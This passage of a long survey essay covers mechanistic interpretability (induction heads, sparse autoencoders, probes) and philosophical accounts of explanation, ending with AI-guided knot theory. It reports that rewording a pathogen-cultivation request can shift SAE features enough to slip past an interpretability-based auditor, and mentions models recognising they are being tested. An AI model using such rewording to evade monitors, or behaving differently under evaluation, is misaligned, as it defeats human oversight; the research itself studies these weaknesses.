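The procedure is the same whatever A and B are. It even works on random sequences that the model can't have memorised, and the researchers use such sequences to identify induction heads.

If this account is right, switching off induction heads should make a model worse at using earlier parts of its input. Researchers switch off a head by setting its output to zero or to its average value. Since removing any part of a network might do some damage, a careful experiment compares the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does.

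Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads more than 50,000 times across their models. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, because a model that uses context should predict later tokens better. In small models without MLPs, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads.

The researchers also made a prediction that could have failed. Models with a single layer barely improve with more context, which fits the account because an induction head needs an earlier head to build on. If that is the reason, giving each head direct access to the preceding token should let a one-layer model gain the ability. The researchers made this change to some models, and the one-layer models gained the ability.

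Their boldest suggestion was that induction heads might account for most in-context learning (the use of earlier text to improve later predictions) in large models too. They rated their evidence for this as only correlational, since they had not run the removal experiments on their largest models. They did have some striking examples, including a head in a model with 13 billion parameters (internal numbers) that passed the random-sequence test and also matched words across English, French and German.

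### A correction

"In-context learning" also commonly means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as English words followed by their French translations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether induction heads explain this ability in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The rival explanation involved function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find them, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples. If the right answer became more likely, that head was carrying information about the task.

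Some heads behave partly like both types, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed performance on the tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads seriously harmed performance, even when the researchers spared the strongest induction heads. Yet on the older measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token and the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The original experiments had measured a real effect, but others had taken them to explain a different ability with the same name.

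Researchers are still refining the result. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models depend more on induction heads if they gain layers during training or reuse the same layers repeatedly. In all the models it compares, function-vector heads still matter more than induction heads for learning from examples. Across these studies, researchers made a claim about models' internals, others found where it failed, and later work began to show what the answer depends on.

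### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads are relatively easy to study because they move information between identifiable tokens. MLPs are harder because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal Latin and pictures of cats, and so has no useful label. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that re-expresses a model's activity as many features, of which only a few are active at any time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the calculation. If h is the list of numbers for one token, the SAE computes

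z = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z is the list of features, which is much longer than h, and φ is a function that sets many of them to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h while few features are active. Software then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. One feature in one of Anthropic's models, for example, activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

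An SAE is a second model that imitates part of the model being explained, so the worry about faithfulness applies to it too. Ladner and Althoff illustrate this with a request about cultivating a pathogen. An auditor reading the SAE's features would see the biological sense of "culture" and block the request. After a slight rewording, the dominant features describe workplace culture, and the auditor would allow the request.

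They measured how common such changes are in five families of models, using SAEs and transcoders, a related tool. For each sentence, they compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same, averaged over a model's layers. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 stayed the same.

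The SAE may not be the only cause, because the model's own behaviour can also change. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff also retrained an SAE for GPT-2 to stay accurate under rewording. This cut their proven upper bound on the error by about 90%, but they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, a small, old model.

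A more direct test uses artificial data whose true features researchers already know. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that three of four leading SAE designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the units the network uses.

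### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word. Two describe methods and two describe communities:

- **Narrow technical:** research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- **Broad technical:** any research on a network's internals
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community
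- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpreting AI, especially language models

The work on induction heads meets all four definitions. Some researchers want an even narrower one that requires a complete causal path from input to output, and the work would fail it. For "ABABA", researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern and how it turns the induction head's output into a final prediction.

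Chris Olah, who started OpenAI's interpretability team and later moved to Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, and many of his former colleagues at Google Brain had lost faith in them. Olah recalls a senior colleague telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider the subject.

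A researcher chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" in response to other researchers, whereas a sponsor chose "explainable AI". The name also marked a real difference in method, since tracing how a network's weights combine to detect a curve is very different from highlighting pixels.

The difference shrank when Olah and others turned to language models around 2021. Researchers in natural language processing had studied the insides of these models since at least 2016. They had linked individual neurons to sentiment and grammar, and some had confirmed their findings by intervening on the network. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field, drawn by arguments that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, where the established researchers often didn't see their work. When the two groups met, the established researchers complained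 that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the label "mechanistic" can describe who wrote a paper more than the methods it uses. Their best evidence is that people apply the label inconsistently. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the new community, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that mechanistic work "feels distinct", citing its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. He credited it to a paper that used it to help edit facts stored in a model, but he didn't count that paper as mechanistic. Olah wanted to distance himself from gradient-based attribution methods, but they have since become a standard mechanistic tool.

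This evidence consists of examples and social-media posts, without any count of how often the label is misapplied. Saphra and Wiegreffe are also participants in the dispute. Both worked on language models before the newcomers arrived, and Wiegreffe co-wrote "Attention is not not Explanation". They assign papers to the two communities by the authors' backgrounds, so it is less surprising that the communities differ in background. Even without a count, a definition is flawed if it includes a technique but excludes the paper that Nanda credited with it.

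Researchers have strong incentives to use the name. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. When a professor at Cornell Tech asked prospective doctoral students what excited them most, an overwhelming share said "mechanistic interpretability". Student societies at elite universities discuss it over free meals. Established researchers then began using the name for what they were already doing, much as materials scientists once adopted "nanotechnology".

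This makes the name a poor guide to what a paper contains, but the work can still be substantive. Others can test the claim that a particular attention head causes a particular prediction, whatever researchers call the work.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of the fish's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance.

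*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. An analysis shouldn't find a learned mechanism in a network with random weights. Yet researchers have reported plausible findings in such networks from saliency maps, SAEs, probes and even some causal methods. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's internal activity.

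The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the real one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and with only 20 it is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe:

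| Property | Model | Result against 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | BERT | No layer was distinguishable from random |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were better |
| Location of named places | Pythia-160m | Later layers were clearly better |

The probe could predict a review's sentiment far better than chance from every layer of the trained BERT, an early language model, but it could also do so from the random networks. This is easier to explain than the salmon result, because a review containing "wonderful" is probably positive, and the word leaves a trace in the network's activity even if the weights are random. The probe correctly detected that the information was there, but this doesn't show that the network had learned to work it out.

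The third result is good news for the field because it held up in a demanding comparison. The random networks in that test kept the trained model's representations of individual words, which already contained a good deal of geographic information, but the trained layers still added more.

Randomised copies can't solve another problem the paper raises, which is that several explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Its example is a tiny system with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. An explanation that mentions only A reproduces the system's behaviour perfectly, and so does one that mentions only B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

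Forcing a unit to be 1 when X is 0 does distinguish between the explanations. If the researcher forces A, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that mentions only B. Forcing B likewise rules out the explanation that mentions only A. Only the explanation that mentions both units is right in every case.

A component may contribute to a network's output even if switching it off has no effect, because another component may compensate. Yin and Steinhardt's result therefore calls for caution, since the function-vector heads they left on might have compensated for the induction heads they switched off. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would settle such a question.

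### Three standards

In the position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues judge four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could show it to be wrong, reproducible if it holds up across repeated runs and small changes to the input, and predictive if it specifies what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried yet.

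| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

"Attention" here means explaining a model's output by how much weight the model gives each token. A concept bottleneck model has to predict concepts chosen by experts before it gives its answer. In one study of knee X-rays, specialists corrected some of these predictions, and the model's assessments of arthritis improved significantly. But experts have to choose new concepts for each task.

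One argument against SAEs is that their features depend heavily on their training data. In one experiment, a feature connected with refusing requests appeared when researchers used chat conversations, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also describe a success, a project called Sieve that used SAE features for regular expressions, a notation for searching text, to change how a model wrote code.

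The scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and each covers a wide range of work. Probing gets its only "yes" for reproducibility, but the sentiment probes on BERT would also have given much the same result every time, and they revealed nothing that the network had learned. The table has no row for experiments that switch off components, which provide the strongest evidence on induction heads. Lee and colleagues do discuss causal methods in general, which they think come closer to making falsifiable claims. But they also think many of the features these methods identify affect several behaviours at once or have different effects on similar inputs.

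### The case for interventions

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend mechanistic interpretability on philosophical grounds. They describe most XAI as a "divide-and-conquer" strategy that picks a suitable method for each user and situation. They accept that this can help someone contest a decision, but think it can't reveal how a system works as a whole or how it will behave in new conditions. For that, they recommend studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking it into parts, working out what each part does, and intervening to check.

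Their main example is work by Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers found neurons that seemed to detect curves. These might have been responding to particular curved objects instead, so the team tested them with artificial curves in different colours and fills, and the neurons still responded. The team then traced the connections backwards through five layers and described how simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and then for curves.

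Finally, one of the researchers set weights by hand to build a curve detector with the same structure as the original, and it responded to images in much the same way. This would probably have failed if the description had been badly wrong, so Kästner and Crook call it a severe test. No one has given LIME or SHAP a comparable test, because their explanations don't contain enough detail to rebuild anything.

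Kästner and Crook also discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A saliency map could show that the label mattered, but not why the model relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and lets researchers predict similar ones.

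These cases show that the method can work, but not that it can explain a whole system, as Kästner and Crook want it to. The curve detector accounts for about 50,000 parameters in an image classifier, while a large language model has many billions. A description of every part might also be too long for anyone to learn.

Some researchers are trying to make the tests stricter. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes setting a numerical pass mark before analysing a network, so that nobody can quietly weaken a claim that falls short. Three of the project's most useful results came from missing such marks. In one, a popular shortcut for estimating the effect of patching each component gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training.

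### What laboratories have done with it

The researchers at France's data-protection authority described a division of labour in which the people who build AI models leave explaining them to others. Mechanistic interpretability doesn't fit this well, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all done it themselves. A company can still benefit from appearing to understand its models, so it matters whether the findings have changed what any of these companies does.

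The best-documented change is the decision by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced in 2025, to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They decided this partly because of their tests of whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute.

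Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on other tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data. SAEs seemed promising at first, but simpler methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that good results often disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative for comparison, although they had wanted SAEs to win. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But researchers who publish results against their own favoured tool are doing the opposite of what one would expect from the function claim.

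Those results show that probes are better detectors, but not that they explain the model better, because a probe that reliably flags harmful prompts is useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. The comparison also gives some support to Saphra and Wiegreffe, because language researchers were using probes years before the mechanistic community adopted them.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's team then moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team now measures progress on test tasks and tries simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. It develops new methods only when these fail.

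Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, cited in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), is the closest case to a finding about internals affecting work on a commercial model. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in tests a bad guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Simple activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods. This is evidence that a laboratory has found a practical use for intervening on a model's internals, but not that it made a different decision about releasing the model.

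*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, criticizes this change of direction. It argues that if researchers judge work on internals by whether it beats simpler methods at a task, they will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a real danger, since a linear probe can score best while explaining very little. But measuring performance can also help researchers understand a model. Yin and Steinhardt found the flaw in the accepted account of in-context learning by removing attention heads and counting how many answers the models got wrong.

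## When a model counts as explaining its domain

Experiments on attention heads can show how a language model predicts the next word, but not whether a model that predicts sentences well explains anything about language. The linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, argued about that second question in 2011.

### Chomsky and Norvig

At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked about the growing use of probabilities learned from enormous amounts of experience, according to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*. Noam Chomsky answered that statistical models of language had produced some successes and many failures. He mainly objected to measuring success by "approximating unanalyzed data", which he thought was new in the history of science, and wanted principles instead. According to ZNetwork's *Where Artificial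 Intelligence Went Wrong*, he sees language as a computational system that is rooted in human biology and can't usefully be broken down into associations.

Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* responds to the criticisms that statistical models can't capture grammar and that they provide no insight even when they work.

The first charge goes back to 1957, when Chomsky criticised models that choose each word based only on the last few. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment", the verb must change to "fiddle" if the subject changes to "I". With enough repetitions of "ever", the subject is too far back for the model to use. Norvig accepts this, but only as a criticism of that type of model. Chomsky also pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, although English speakers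 had encountered neither. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books from 1800 to 1954, and it rated the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable. Today's language models write fluent English, so Norvig has won this part of the argument.

The charge about insight is harder to answer, and some of Norvig's own examples support it. He checked the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of text. It was right 75% of the time, while "I before E" alone was right 79% of the time. He notes that a large table of letter frequencies could be far more accurate than either, but would offer no concise insight into how spelling works. Such insight would require a model that represents sounds, syllables and the languages words come from.

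In another example, every US Supreme Court justice at a meeting shakes hands with every other. The number of handshakes among n justices is n(n − 1)/2, but since there are at most nine justices, a table with ten entries gives the same answers. Norvig concludes that people can prefer the formula only for reasons other than the theory itself, such as that the formula would still work if Congress added a tenth justice.

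That reason seems to favour Chomsky. Suppose two of the nine justices refuse to shake hands with each other. Anyone who knows that the formula works because each pair shakes hands once will subtract one from 36. Someone who has only the table has no basis for changing the number. Two descriptions can agree on every case so far and still differ in what a person can work out from them when circumstances change.

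Norvig is more persuasive when he argues that a model can be statistical and still provide insight. The ideal gas law ignores the positions of individual molecules, yet it gives good predictions and an understanding that tracking every molecule would not. He also thinks people can learn from a model with billions of parameters by studying where it succeeds, where it fails and how it improves with more data. His survey of recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes is less persuasive. He judges all of them to be more about accurate modelling than insight, but he admits he may be biased, and a paper reporting the efficiency of a new electrode can leave out the explanation because physicists have already supplied it.

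Norvig's title refers to a 2001 essay by the statistician Leo Breiman, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Statisticians in one culture assume their data came from a process of a known form, such as a linear equation with random noise, and estimate its parameters. Those in the other treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman, who developed random forests, defended the second culture. He warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted equation describe the model's mechanism, which may differ from nature's. The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011) places Norvig in the second culture too, quoting his belief that "nature's black box cannot necessarily be described by a simple model".

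Breiman's warning that a model's mechanism may differ from nature's is a good reason not to trust an equation just because it is readable. The warning applies equally to an accurate neural network.

### Laws, causes and mechanisms

Philosophers of science have several accounts of explanation, and each requires more than accurate prediction. Chomsky's example, why an English speaker says "she fiddles" and not "she fiddle", can illustrate the main ones.

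In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain a fact is to derive it from true premises, including at least one law that the argument needs. For example, we can derive the fact that a speaker says "she fiddles" from the premises that English verbs in the present tense take an -s after a third-person singular subject and that "she" is such a subject. A rule of English is hardly a law of nature, but it plays the same part in the argument. Hempel later allowed statistical laws that only make the conclusion probable. On this account, a model has to supply a true generalisation to explain its domain. A list of a billion correct sentences wouldn't qualify because it contains no law, even though it might predict most verbs.

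Deriving a fact isn't enough to explain it, though. A listener can use the same rule to derive from the word "fiddles" that the subject is third-person singular, but the verb's ending doesn't explain why the speaker was talking about one other person.

Causal accounts avoid this problem. According to the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation shows what would have been different if something else had changed. Replacing "she" with "I" removes the -s from the verb, but adding ten more "evers" does not affect it. To explain in this sense, a model must correctly predict the effects of changes, including changes that never occur in its data. If nearly all the training sentences with "she" also mentioned electrical equipment, a model could learn to predict the -s from the word "electrical". It would predict similar sentences well, and the mistake would show only when someone changed one of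 the two words and kept the other.

A third type of account requires a mechanism, meaning the parts and activities that regularly produce the result. For the verb, this might be one part of the speaker's mind that keeps track of the subject and another that uses this information when the verb comes up. If researchers found parts of a language model that do these jobs, they could explain the model's choice of verb. To explain the speaker's choice, they would also need evidence that people have corresponding parts. According to Norvig, Chomsky objects that statistical models simulate language in entirely the wrong way, because people turn a meaning into a tree of phrases and then into words, without consulting probabilities. Norvig replies that listeners, at least, have to use probability to work out what a speaker most likely meant from noisy sound.

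### Do these accounts apply to neural networks?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that XAI researchers have duplicated earlier work, because existing accounts of explanation already apply to neural networks. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In testing, its classifications matched expert assessments 77% of the time.

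Explaining one classification by derivation means listing the network's structure, all its weights and the image's pixel values, adding the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, and calculating the result. Erasmus and colleagues also give a statistical explanation of the network's accuracy, based on how engineers trained it, and a causal explanation, in which signals pass between nodes. In a mechanistic explanation, the nodes and layers are the parts and signalling is their activity.

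"What Is Interpretability?" argues that complexity never makes something less explainable. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from 50 more detailed laws that together imply the first. The longer derivation is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. On this view, developers who choose a more complex and more accurate network give up understanding, not explainability. Interpretation then means turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand.

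This account is consistent, but it makes "explainable" a very weak claim. People who ask for explainable AI don't want a list of millions of weights. Boge and Mosig call the account "very sketchy" and point out that it doesn't match what XAI methods do.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez goes further and denies that any of the four accounts fits. One of his objections is that Hempel's laws must be general, while a trained network is a long list of particular numbers. Erasmus and colleagues could reply by treating the weights as particular facts and the rules of arithmetic as the general premises. An explanation of why a clock struck twelve similarly combines the general laws of mechanics with the arrangement of that clock's gears.

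Páez also argues that an explanation must be true, and that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different sets of weights would have been equally accurate. Someone who has only the training data can't tell which weights the network has, but an engineer who has the network can read them from a file. The objection therefore works only against outsiders' explanations of secret models.

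Páez objects to causal explanations because a network is a mathematical object, so "signals" between its nodes are only an analogy. This is a problem for accounts that require physical processes. It matters less for Woodward's, since researchers can change a number inside a running network and watch the output change, as they did with induction heads. Páez thinks a theory like Woodward's would have been a more natural choice. Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's theory aside because it asks for explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", which they regard as a matter of quality.

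Páez thinks the word "explanation" can't be rescued, so he would rather talk about "understandable AI". He argues that people understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for example to predict what it will do in a new case, to repair it or to game it. A simplified stand-in for the system can give them this ability without being strictly true, as long as it is "true enough". This view has the advantage that researchers can test it on people. In an experiment Páez cites, counterfactual explanations alone did not improve participants' ability to predict a system's advice or identify the factor behind it. Rules helped them identify the factor but not predict advice in new situations.

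His first example of a stand-in, the Bayesian rule list for predicting strokes, is a poor one because it doesn't imitate another model. Its builders trained it on patients' data, and it makes its own predictions. A more basic difficulty is that people can use a false account successfully. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, describe the philosopher Juan Durán's comparison of typical post hoc explanations to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which reproduces their apparent backward motion but doesn't explain it. They are more optimistic than Durán about simplified models, but they see a special problem with neural networks. An economist who builds a simple model of a market knows what she has left out, whereas someone who simplifies a neural network usually doesn't know how it works, and so can't tell when the missing parts will matter.

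Neither side of this dispute shows that a network explains its domain. A complete derivation from the weights would explain why the network classified a woman's breast tissue as dense, but not why the tissue is dense.

### Sullivan on the link to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, rather than a model's complexity, is often what prevents people from learning about the world from the model. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents.

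She starts with a model that anyone can understand. The economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. After several rounds the board is segregated, although the rule doesn't require any coin to have a majority of its own type nearby. The model shows how mild preferences could lead to segregation, but it doesn't show that real cities became segregated this way. Researchers couldn't learn that by studying the coins for longer. They needed evidence about why people move house, and some limited evidence of this kind appeared only many years later.

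Sullivan then compares neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Because doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, she argues, the network can help explain why a doctor should biopsy a particular mole, and it may find new visual patterns for researchers to investigate. Its developers trained it mainly on photographs of white skin, so this holds only for some patients.

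The other network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both orientation and face shape. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan adds that other evidence counts against the theory. However accurate the network is, it can't explain why people differ in orientation.

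A third network, which predicts diseases from the records of about 700,000 patients, did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests was a weak predictor of the disease. If they are right, the network was partly predicting diseases from doctors' earlier suspicions. As with asthma and pneumonia, a pattern in the records reflected what doctors did as well as what was wrong with the patients.

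The comparison supports Sullivan's main claim, since more transparency alone wouldn't have turned the dating photographs into evidence about hormones. But opacity can still be a problem. Knoks and Raleigh object that Schelling decided in advance what each coin stood for, whereas nobody labels the features inside a neural network. Researchers can't look for evidence that a feature matters in the world until they know what the feature is. Sullivan accepts that they need some general idea of what a network relies on, and suggests that saliency maps can provide it. That is optimistic, because some of those maps barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

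The later paper *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* gives transparency a larger role. It argues that when mistakes would be more harmful, researchers need both more evidence from outside the model and more transparency about its inner workings.

### From an explanation to a hypothesis

Boge and Mosig think XAI can contribute to real scientific understanding by showing what a model has learned from the data, even without showing how the model works. For that, scientists have to make XAI part of their research, and the output of an XAI method has to be testable.

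Suppose a network finds tumours in slides of tissue, and a saliency map highlights certain regions. A biologist has to turn the map into a claim about cancer that can be true or false, such as "the highlighted cells contain an unusual amount of this protein, and the protein helps the tumour grow". She can then stain the tissue to look for the protein, and block it in living cells to see whether growth slows.

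If either result is negative, the map may have misrepresented the network, or it may have been accurate and the network used a feature that accompanies tumours without contributing to them. To find out which, researchers have to experiment on both the network and the cells. They could edit the highlighted regions of the image and see whether the network's output changes. If it does, the network depends on those regions, and the claim about the protein is wrong.

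This demand answers part of Lipton's old complaint, because it gives at least one use of the word "explanation" a definite way to fail.

### Is reality the target?

In the 2026 position paper *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi argues that researchers in the field disagree because they have ignored the right target, the true causal model of the system being explained. Many researchers say that nobody can check explanations because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Karimi replies that the causal model is the correct answer, and that the target of XAI is therefore "reality itself".

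A structural causal model consists of an equation for each variable, showing how it depends on its causes, and the probabilities of any outside influences. Anyone with the right equations can calculate what people will observe, what will happen if somebody intervenes, and what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Karimi sorts the questions people ask in XAI into six types, covering the data, the workings of the model and individual decisions. According to two theorems, the true causal model is enough to answer all six types, and any other causal model will get at least one of them wrong.

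The second theorem is less informative than it sounds, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines a complete and accurate answer as the one the true causal model gives, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi denies that this makes the theorem a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which statisticians use as a standard although they rarely have it.

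A simple version of the pneumonia case, with invented numbers, shows a problem with calling reality the target. Let asthma be 1 for patients who have it and 0 for others, and suppose the hospital gives intensive care to exactly those patients:

intensive care = asthma

risk of death (%) = 10 + 5 × asthma − 8 × intensive care

In the hospital's records, asthmatics die 7% of the time and other patients 10% of the time. A model trained on asthma alone therefore learns

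predicted risk (%) = 10 − 3 × asthma

This model predicts the records perfectly, but an accurate explanation of its scores would still be badly wrong about the disease. The model subtracts three points for asthma, whereas asthma raises the risk by five points when the level of care stays the same. If the hospital relied on the model and sent an asthmatic home without intensive care, her risk would be 15%, not 7%.

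An explanation can therefore target either the environment or the network's workings. Karimi partly accepts this, and assigns questions about the first to a causal model of the world and questions about the second to a causal model of the network. Software is part of reality too, so one large set of equations could cover both the hospital and its computer. But people would still have to decide which part they were asking about, and the slogan leaves that decision out.

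Karimi's argument is strongest for advice, which depends on both targets. The refused applicant described earlier would just have passed with an address in a favoured district. If the lender tells her this and she borrows €1,000 to move there, she loses three points for the extra debt and is refused again. The lender's explanation was true of its formula, but the formula can't show what moving costs. Karimi criticises counterfactual explanations because they treat features as if people could change each one separately.

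Karimi concedes that finding the world's causal model is the hard part. The pneumonia records would look the same if asthma really protected patients and intensive care did nothing. The hospital could not tell these two possibilities apart with any amount of such data, and would need medical knowledge or an experiment. Karimi argues that facing this problem openly is still better than inventing more methods without a standard for judging them, and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect a bias or an anomaly.

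### What a model would have to do

These arguments suggest six conditions for saying that a model explains its domain. The physicists and mathematicians who have tried to learn from models of orbits and knots met some of them and not others. Each condition has somebody who would reject it:

1. The model predicts new cases accurately. Chomsky would reject this as the measure of success, because he thinks science looks for principles and not for a close match to raw data.
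2. Somebody can state concisely what the model has learned. Norvig would object that nature need not have a simple description.
3. Evidence from outside the model supports that statement. Breiman would probably have found this too strict, since he judged models mainly by how well they predicted data they had not seen.
4. The statement correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes in the domain. Hempel would not require this, because he thought derivation from a true law was enough.
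5. The statement is strictly true. Páez would settle for "true enough", if people can use it successfully.
6. People can understand it. Erasmus and colleagues would reject this, because they think an explanation that nobody understands is still an explanation.

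## Knots, chess and planetary orbits: what models have taught about their domains

Accurate prediction is the easiest of these conditions to test, because the test needs only data the model has not seen. The others depend on what people can learn from a model and how they check it. Teams working on knots, chess and planetary orbits have tried to learn from their models, with very different results.

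### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone bends or stretches the string without cutting it. Geometric invariants, such as a volume, describe the space around the knot. Algebraic invariants include the signature, which is a whole number. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, and hardly any results connected them.

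*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney tested their suspicion that a knot's geometry might largely determine its signature. They calculated invariants for about 2.7 million knots and trained a small neural network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants alone. On knots it had not seen, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. This gave the team good reason to think that a pattern existed, but they didn't know what it was.

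To find out, they used gradients, as saliency maps do, to measure how sensitive the network was to each invariant. It was most sensitive to three numbers, a length λ and the two parts of a complex number μ, which together describe the shape of a tube-like surface around the knot. The team then trained a second network on only these three numbers, and it did as well as the first. This tested the attribution, because the second network would have done worse if the prediction had required any other information.

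The mathematicians took over from there. They combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = real part of (λ ÷ μ)

The slope describes a path on the tube. The path starts on a loop that goes once around the tube, leaves it at a right angle and runs straight along the tube until it meets the loop again. The slope is the number of times the path winds around the tube on the way, which need not be a whole number. A simple linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature 78% of the time, as the network had, so the slope accounted for all of the network's accuracy.

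The signature is roughly half the slope, and the team's first conjecture limited how far apart the two could be:

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians then tried to break it by building about 36,000 unusual knots from repeated braid patterns, and they found counterexamples. They went on to prove a corrected version:

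|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ r³

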